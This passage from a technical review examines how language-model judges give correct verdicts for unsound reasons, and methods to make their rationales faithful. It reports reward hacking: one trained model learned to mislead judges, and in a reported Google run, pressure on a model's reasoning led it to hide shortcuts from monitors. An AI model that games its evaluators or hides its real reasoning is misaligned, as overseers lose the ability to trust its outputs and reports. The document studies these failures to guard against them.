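These results depend on the reference judgements, all of which Gemini 3 Pro wrote. For HelpSteer3, it merged several annotators' comments into one judgement. RewardBench 2 and PPE supply only verdicts, so Gemini wrote rationales to fit those verdicts. It then graded every judge's rationales against these references.

Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the judges under test, and it had the lowest spurious correctness on all three sets.

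| Judge | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning, second on all three | 11.7% | 3.4% | 6.9% |

Some of this lead may be skill, but a model that assesses the same pair twice will tend to pick out the same points and then rate its two accounts as agreeing. The PPE result is the most suspicious because Gemini 3 Pro's label accuracy there was only 62.7%, lower than that of much weaker judges, yet its reasons almost always matched the reference when its verdict was right.

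That accuracy also means that Gemini disagreed with the human choice on 37% of the PPE pairs when it judged them without seeing that choice. When it wrote the references, it had to justify those choices anyway. It was prompted not to decide the winner itself and, if it found no important difference between the answers, to explain how minor factors such as tone, brevity or formatting justified the label. A reference could therefore say that A wins because of its bullet points, and a judge that gave the same reason would count as sound.

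The training data has the same weakness. Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the training references and the test references for the R-Align judges, so some of the fall in spurious correctness may come from the judges learning what Gemini usually mentions.

Lai and colleagues answer part of this criticism with a human check. They took 53 HelpSteer3 pairs on which Qwen3-14B had given the right verdict, and asked people whether each rationale was consistent with the reference. Gemini's decisions had an F1 score of 0.90 against the human ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so Gemini seems good at comparing a rationale with a reference. The check doesn't show that the references are right, because the annotators took them as given. It also covers only HelpSteer3, where the references draw on human comments, and not the two sets where Gemini had only a verdict.

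Another objection is that there can be several good reasons for the same verdict. On the tides pair, a judge might write that only A explains why the far-side water lags behind. That reason is sound, but it could fail a comparison with a reference that stresses B's mistake about the bulge. Lai and colleagues reply that strong models from different companies rarely fail this comparison, so good judges must largely agree on the reasons. That may be true, but models can also agree because they learned similar habits.

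The measured rate of unsound reasoning depends on the reference used to check it. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared rationales directly with human comments on HelpSteer3 and found flawed reasoning behind 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts. Lai and colleagues put that model's spurious correctness on the same dataset at 12.4%. Such figures are useful for comparing judges under one method, but not as absolute rates.

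Even a perfect reference can only show that a judge stated a sound reason. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer, and A is longer. With R-Align, the judge can learn to earn the full reward by adding "B explains the wrong bulge" to its verdict, while still choosing A for its length.

### Asking a model whether a reason is sound

Developers could avoid references by asking a language model whether each rationale is sound. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this on 49 rationales they had labelled by hand as correct or flawed. The table shows how often each model's assessment matched the label.

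| Model | Without a reference | Compared with the main points of human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 73.5% |

The sample is small, but the differences are large. Without human comments, GPT-5 mini did no better than chance. GPT-4o mini did much worse than chance, so its mistakes must have been systematic.

Newer models also have trouble with this on some questions. Arunkumar studied explanations of denied requests in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (November 2026). In one case, a family applies for public housing but has too much in assets and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. A model correctly explains that the family's assets exceed the limit. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it is refused again because it still owns the home.

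Arunkumar calls an explanation valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. A program can check this exactly from the rules. Three judges each rated 2,800 explanations, written by 20 models, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the probability that a judge rated a randomly chosen valid explanation higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the ratings separated valid from invalid explanations no better than chance.

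| Judge | Share rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | Separation when asked if the reasons are true | Separation when asked if acting on them would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges did better than the middle column suggests. "Invalid" here means that the explanation doesn't help the person, but its reasons can still be true, as in the housing case. A judge asked only about truth was right to approve that explanation. But the same ratings barely reflected whether an explanation named a reason that the rules had applied, with a separation of 0.54 to 0.56. These judges approved nearly everything when the question was general.

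A question about consequences worked much better, at least for the two stronger judges. Arunkumar could tell which judges to trust only because a program had computed the right answers, and no such program exists for most comparisons between chatbot answers.

*RGDT-Bench* (2026) also covers decisions made under written rules, with similarly poor results. Among correct decisions, the best of 18 automatic evaluators scored 57.3% at telling complete justifications from incomplete ones, where chance is 50%.

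Some developers still train without references. Sun, Bai and colleagues (*Judging the Justification*, 2026) check whether each rationale is valid and supports its verdict. When several judgements of the same pair of answers reach the correct verdict, they train the judge to prefer the better-justified ones. They report better rationales and a gain of up to 14.8 points in accuracy, counting a verdict only if it stays the same when the order of the answers is swapped.

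### Learning the reference judge's reasoning

A developer can also train a judge to imitate a stronger judge's reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in March 2026 in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, with gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. This judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned from its scores. Some learned to output only a score. Others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then trained with reinforcement learning on the scores. Liu and colleagues used each judge to train other models and had the reference judge grade the results.

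Models trained with score-only judges eventually earned nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger score-only judges only delayed this. When models were trained with reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters, their scores from both the training judge and the reference judge kept rising.

Access to the reference judge's reasoning was essential. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, the four-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the reference judge fell only from 85.9 to 85.1, where 100 is perfect agreement. But the models trained with it failed in the same way as those trained with score-only judges. As with RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two judges with similar results on a fixed test had very different effects in training. Giving a score-only judge grading criteria written by the reference judge raised its agreement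 from 87.8 to 89.7, but didn't prevent the failure either.

Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 outputs from one of the successful models, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with the four-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The model had stopped doing what users asked and had learned a consistent way of misleading the judge into giving high marks. Even after they rewrote the reference judge's instructions to guard against this pattern, that judge failed to detect it.

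The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A judge that learns a stronger judge's reasoning may also learn its weaknesses, which would explain why the same outputs mislead both, but not why they misled GPT-4.1.

Arena-Hard is also one of the three conversation tests on which the R-Align judges produced their largest gains. Lai and colleagues used a different training setup, penalised overlong answers, and report no such deception. But people would need to read the answers to tell whether they improved, because a higher score from a language-model judge can't show this.

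## Making the verdict depend on the written reasons

A judge that has learned to write "B explains the wrong bulge" may still choose answer A because A is longer. To make that reason faithful, a developer has to change how the judge reaches its verdict, or at least test whether the reason affects the verdict. Researchers have tried making the judge collect evidence before it compares the answers, checking reasons by editing the answers, and training on explanations derived from a model's measured behaviour.

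### Collecting the evidence first

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (May 2026) tests a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference on judges that compare two summaries of a document:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, and quotes or cites the passage behind each note. It gives no verdict yet.
2. It may not change the notes after that. Using only the notes, it scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
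3. The summary with the higher total wins, and the judge justifies the verdict in one sentence that refers to the notes.

Let x be the texts, c an irrelevant label, n the notes and v the verdict. If the procedure works as intended, the probability of a set of notes and a verdict is

p(n | x, c) × p(v | n)

The second factor contains neither x nor c, so a label can affect the verdict only by affecting the notes. In an ordinary judgement, the label can also affect the verdict directly.

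The paper compares this procedure with a prompt for a direct verdict and a prompt that lists the same four criteria. It uses five conditions:

- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Truth:** labels identify one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older program that extracts sentences.
- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** badges that sound credible but carry no information.
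- **Reveal-After:** the judge gives a verdict with the swapped labels, then sees the correct ones and may revise it.

In most of the tests, a single language model had written both summaries, so the labels were partly made up even under Truth. Two annotators checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. A good judge should therefore nearly always answer "tie".

The table averages the results of five judges with seven to nine billion parameters, each of which compared 1,000 pairs. All figures are percentages.

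| Condition | Direct verdict: picks summary 1 | Criteria: picks summary 1 | Criteria: tie | Proof-Before-Preference: picks summary 1 | Proof-Before-Preference: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 50.6 | 14.5 | 76.3 | 5.4 | 89.3 |
| Truth | 92.2 | 78.6 | 14.4 | 5.8 | 88.7 |
| Flip | 86.2 | 78.1 | 14.0 | 5.7 | 88.7 |
| Placebo | 75.8 | 57.7 | 15.8 | 5.9 | 88.6 |

Labels pushed the judges strongly towards summary 1 under the first two prompts and had almost no effect under Proof-Before-Preference. Swapping the labels didn't reverse the verdicts, so the judges weren't simply following the words on them. With the direct prompt, Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs under both Truth and Flip.

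The Reveal-After results are also odd. Judges changed 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts after seeing the correct labels, compared with 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference. Mistral changed 76% of its verdicts, even though it had chosen summary 1 every time with either set of labels. It may have treated the correction as a sign that its first verdict was wrong.

#### Separate measures for verdicts and rationales

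*Faithful or Fabricated?* also measures whether a label changes the rationale when the verdict stays the same, which verdict shift and acknowledgement rates don't capture.

For verdicts, the paper divides the number that moved towards the side a label favours by the number that moved at all, including into ties. This ratio can be misleading when few verdicts move. Under Proof-Before-Preference, the Truth labels moved ten of Qwen's 1,000 verdicts towards the favoured side and three the other way, which gives a high ratio of 0.77 (10/13) even though only 1.3% of verdicts moved. With the direct prompt, the ratio was 1 and 29% of Qwen's verdicts moved.

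A label can evidently influence a judge's explanation without changing its verdict. To test this, the paper converts each explanation to an embedding and checks whether it is closer to a description of the favoured label or of the other one. Where the verdict hadn't changed, Mistral's explanations scored about 0.43 for agreement with the label, Llama's 0.25 to 0.35, and the other judges' at most 0.10.

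A second measure, the distance between the explanations with and without labels, is harder to believe. The paper defines it as (1 − cosine similarity) / 2 and reports values of 0.75 to 0.81. These values would mean that the two embeddings point in largely opposite directions, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts.

In another test, the team padded one summary with redundant text. The padding moved at most 2% of verdicts towards that summary under Proof-Before-Preference, compared with 4% to 11% for direct verdicts and 9% to 14% with criteria. Proof-Before-Preference also had the lowest share of explanations whose language matched the cue, at 15% to 26%.

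These results suggest that the procedure changes the verdict as well as the text, but a judge that answered "tie" to everything would do even better on the label tests. The paper also includes pairs with a clear winner, in which judges preferred a language model's summary to an extracted one at least 97% of the time. But it doesn't break those results down by prompt, so they can't show whether Proof-Before-Preference overlooks real differences.

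The comparison also changes two things at once. Proof-Before-Preference locks the notes and puts them before the verdict, whereas the output format for the other two prompts puts the verdict before the explanation. Some or all of the benefit may come from the order, and locking the notes may add little. Testing a version with notes first but no lock would separate the two effects.

#### Bias in the choice of notes

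Bias can still enter through p(n | x, c), because the judge sees the labels while it writes the notes. Suppose the prompt attributes answer B on the tides to an expert. The judge might note that B gives "a clear account of how the Moon attracts water" and that A's phrase "lags behind" is hard to picture. Both notes are defensible and cite the text, but scores based on them will favour B. The agent judges shifted in a similar way when they marked down a report for a missing link after reading an expert's note.

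The restriction to written reasons is also weaker than the formula implies. In the printed prompt, the summaries and their labels stay in view during scoring, and only an instruction limits the judge to its notes. A developer could enforce the restriction by passing the notes to a fresh copy of the judge that sees neither the summaries nor the labels. If repeating this with the labels swapped changed the fresh copy's verdict, that would show that the notes carry the bias.

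Hiding the labels before the judge writes any notes is simpler, but a developer can't hide length or style the same way. A judge biased toward long answers can write more favorable notes about them, each supported by a real quotation.

Another option is to fix the criteria in advance. Meng and Mao (2025), in *Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators*, use a search procedure to find scoring rules that fit human scores, then put the rules in the judge's prompt. For a seven-billion-parameter judge of summaries, this raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.40 to 0.46. They also train a judge to apply the rules, but the reward depends only on how close its scores are to the human ones and whether they put two texts in the right order, so the judge could earn the full reward while ignoring the rules it cites.

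### Checking a reason by editing the answer

If a judge really prefers A for a feature that B lacks, adding the feature to B should raise B's score. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, turn this idea into a training signal. Their targets are conventional reward models, which output only a number, so a separate language model called the explainer supplies the reasons. The method, published in September 2026, has four steps:

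1. The reward model scores two answers, and the explainer proposes features that the higher-scoring answer shows more strongly.
2. An editing model adds one feature to the lower-scoring answer and, separately, removes it from the higher-scoring answer.
3. The reward model scores both edited versions. The explanation passes if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.
4. The explainer trains by DPO to prefer explanations that passed to ones that failed.

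With r for the reward model's score, A for the higher-scoring answer, B for the lower-scoring one and m for the feature, a successful explanation satisfies

r(B with m added) > r(B) and r(A with m removed) < r(A)

The explainer, Qwen3-4B, starts by imitating GPT-4o's explanations of 4,825 pairs. These explanations are ordinary pseudo-labels, but the labels in the fourth step come from the reward model's behaviour. The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed both edits on 300 new pairs, with three explanations each.

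| Reward model | GPT-4o's explanations | Explainer after imitation | Explainer after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-V2 1.7B | 35.0 | 27.1 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1 | 38.0 | 42.9 |

The small explainer beat GPT-4o on all three, presumably because GPT-4o had to guess what the reward model scored highly. A language model given both answers and one explanation identified FsfairX's preferred answer 91.6% of the time when the explanation was written after DPO, up from 73.6% before.

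More than half of the explanations still failed, even though the test accepts any change in the right direction, however small. If an edit moved scores up or down at random, one explanation in four would pass both ways.

#### When an edit changes more than one feature

The test is informative only if the edit changes the named feature and little else. In one of the paper's examples, the question is "Why can cattle fly?" and the proposed feature is giving a direct answer before any context. The editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring answer, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But the original answer had wrongly implied that cattle have wings, so the edit also added a clear, correct statement, and the reward model may have responded to that.

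In another example, the proposed feature is asking which kind of wave the user means. When the editor replaced an irrelevant question about the Moon with this one, the score rose by 2.5. Deleting a similar request from the better answer lowered its score by only 0.3, so much of the increase may have come from removing the irrelevant question.

Editing in both directions doesn't catch a side effect that reverses along with the edit. Suppose a reward model rewards only length, and the explainer proposes that it rewards step-by-step explanations. Adding steps makes B longer, and removing them makes A shorter. Both scores move as predicted, so the proposed reason passes and the explainer learns to give a false reason.

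He and colleagues had two models rate, on a ten-point scale, how well the edits made the intended change and preserved the rest. The averages ran from 9.2 to 9.6, though one of the raters, GPT-5 mini, had also made the edits. Reber and colleagues (2024) deal with side effects by rewriting an answer twice, so that both versions they compare are rewrites. A simpler check for length would be to add the same number of words without the feature.

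#### From explanation to repair

The reward model doesn't take the explanation as input, so training the explainer doesn't change the scores. To change them, He and colleagues add a further step. They find pairs on which the reward model disagrees with people and keep the explanations that pass both edits. GPT-5.5 then groups these explanations into likely biases, such as padding, polished wording and repeating the user's details. GPT-4o rewrites losing answers to show each bias, and the reward model is trained on the results, mixed with ordinary preference data.

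After the repair, accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, rose from 70.2% to 77.8% for FsfairX, from 70.2% to 78.7% for RM-Mistral and from 76.9% to 78.0% for Skywork. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data alone raised it to 74.8%, 76.2% and 77.6%, respectively. Accuracy on JudgeBench changed by less than two points in either direction. The repair therefore changes what causes the verdict, but ordinary preference data accounts for a large part of the gain.

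A developer could run the editing test on the reasons in a judge's own rationales and train only on the rationales that pass. This would be stricter than PARROT's filter, which a rationale can pass by naming the winner. "A wins" could not pass the editing test because it contains no feature to edit. But the test would still accept a bad reason if it were faithful, such as "A is longer" when length drives the verdicts.

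### Training on explanations built to be more faithful

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (December 2025) build training explanations directly from a model's behaviour. They study Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The models label tweets as positive or negative, sort news by topic, and decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

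To find the most influential word, a program blanks out each word w of the text x in turn and measures how far the probability of the model's prediction ŷ falls:

I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

If the model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative, and blanking out "hate" lowers the probability of "negative" the most, then "hate" becomes the explanation. Doi and colleagues turn that word into three styles of training example, in which the model names the word, rewrites the sentence with it blanked out, or replaces it with a word such as "love" that should reverse the prediction. They count an explanation as faithful if the corresponding edit changes the model's prediction in a separate session.

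They aptly call these explanations pseudo-faithful. On tweets, the constructed explanations in the naming style passed the test 34.2% of the time for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger one, compared with 12.4% and 13.4% for the models' own explanations, but about two thirds of the training labels still failed. There may often be no single word that is enough to change the prediction. Like other pseudo-labels, these contain errors, but the errors come from the measuring method instead of a teacher model's judgment.

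Each model was trained on 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 of its original instruction examples to limit forgetting. The table shows the percentage of the 13-billion-parameter model's explanations that were faithful before and after training.

| Explanation style | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Blank it out | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
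| Replace it | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Across both models, faithfulness rose in 15 of 18 cases. Training on the correct classifications instead seldom helped much and often lowered it.

A model trained to name influential words in tweets also became better at blanking them out and replacing them. Its naming explanations improved on the other two tasks too, by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news. The other styles transferred poorly between tasks. When the models had no word limit, only the naming style improved consistently at every explanation length.

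The model classifies before it explains, so an explanation can't influence the prediction it describes. The training loss covers only the explanation, but training can still change later predictions by accident. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, but after training on one explanation style, accuracy on news fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the smaller model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the larger one. The labels describe the model as it was before training, so a developer would have to measure the influential words again if its behaviour changed this much.

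A judge's verdict would be harder to explain this way. Removing one word from answer A on the tides is unlikely to change the verdict, so a developer would need to remove whole sentences or ideas. Deleting parts of B also can't reveal the influence of what B leaves out, and its failure to explain the far-side bulge is a sound reason to reject it.

### Prompts against bias

A developer can also try to change the verdict without any training. In October 2026, Yin, Wu and colleagues tested two prompts in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*. One warns the judge about a particular bias before it compares the answers. The other, called self-debiasing, has the judge check its first verdict for signs of that bias and then decide again.

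They tested three judges on seven biases, with 500 examples of each. Self-debiasing improved the results in 20 of 21 cases, all except position bias in gpt-oss-120b. The table shows percentage accuracy for two of the biases.

| Judge | Invented authority: ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing | Length: ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
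| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |

The warning worked better than self-debiasing against invented citations and institutions. Claude initially got 106 of these 500 examples wrong. The warning fixed 62 of the errors, and self-debiasing fixed 28. In its critique, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the wrong answer was relevant to the question. A critique is a kind of rationale, and the judge can write an accurate one without using it to correct the verdict.

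The critique worked better than the warning against length bias, but Claude had to be told what to look for. When the prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias", accuracy was 94.8%, barely above the 94.0% with the ordinary prompt. A developer who doesn't know which bias a judge has may see much smaller gains than those in the table.

Both prompts change the verdicts as well as the wording of the reasons. But in the authority test, the invented citation always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would get a perfect score. To show that the warning makes judges ignore citations, Yin and colleagues would also need examples in which the correct answer has one. Their results are about verdicts, so they don't show whether the final rationales mention the influences that remain.

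### Penalising what a model writes

The opposite approach corrects only the rationale, for example by penalising a judge whenever it gives length as a reason. Google has published evidence that this kind of training can go wrong.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. During training, language about shortcuts, ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant,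 which suggests that the direct pressure caused the decline in the first run.

If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone tracking the vocabulary of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour had become worse.

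A judge could respond in the same way. If it loses reward for writing "A is longer", it can stop preferring long answers, or it can keep preferring them and write "A is more thorough". Either change avoids the penalty, but the second removes the sentence that would have alerted a developer to the bias. The Google run involved a model solving tasks, so it doesn't show how often a judge would do this.

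Rewarding a judge for well-worded reasons has a similar weakness. Under R-Align's reward, a judge that picks the response by its length but writes the expected reason loses reward only on pairs where length leads it to the wrong verdict.

A developer can train the verdict itself by basing the reward on how the verdict responds to an intervention. For the tides pair, the developer could pad answer B with repetition, run the judge again, and reward it only if it picks A both times. The reward would ignore the rationale, so training would not encourage the judge to hide a preference there, and the developer could still read the rationales for signs of other biases. The training would need many kinds of edit, because a judge that has learned to ignore padding may still favor an answer with an invented citation.
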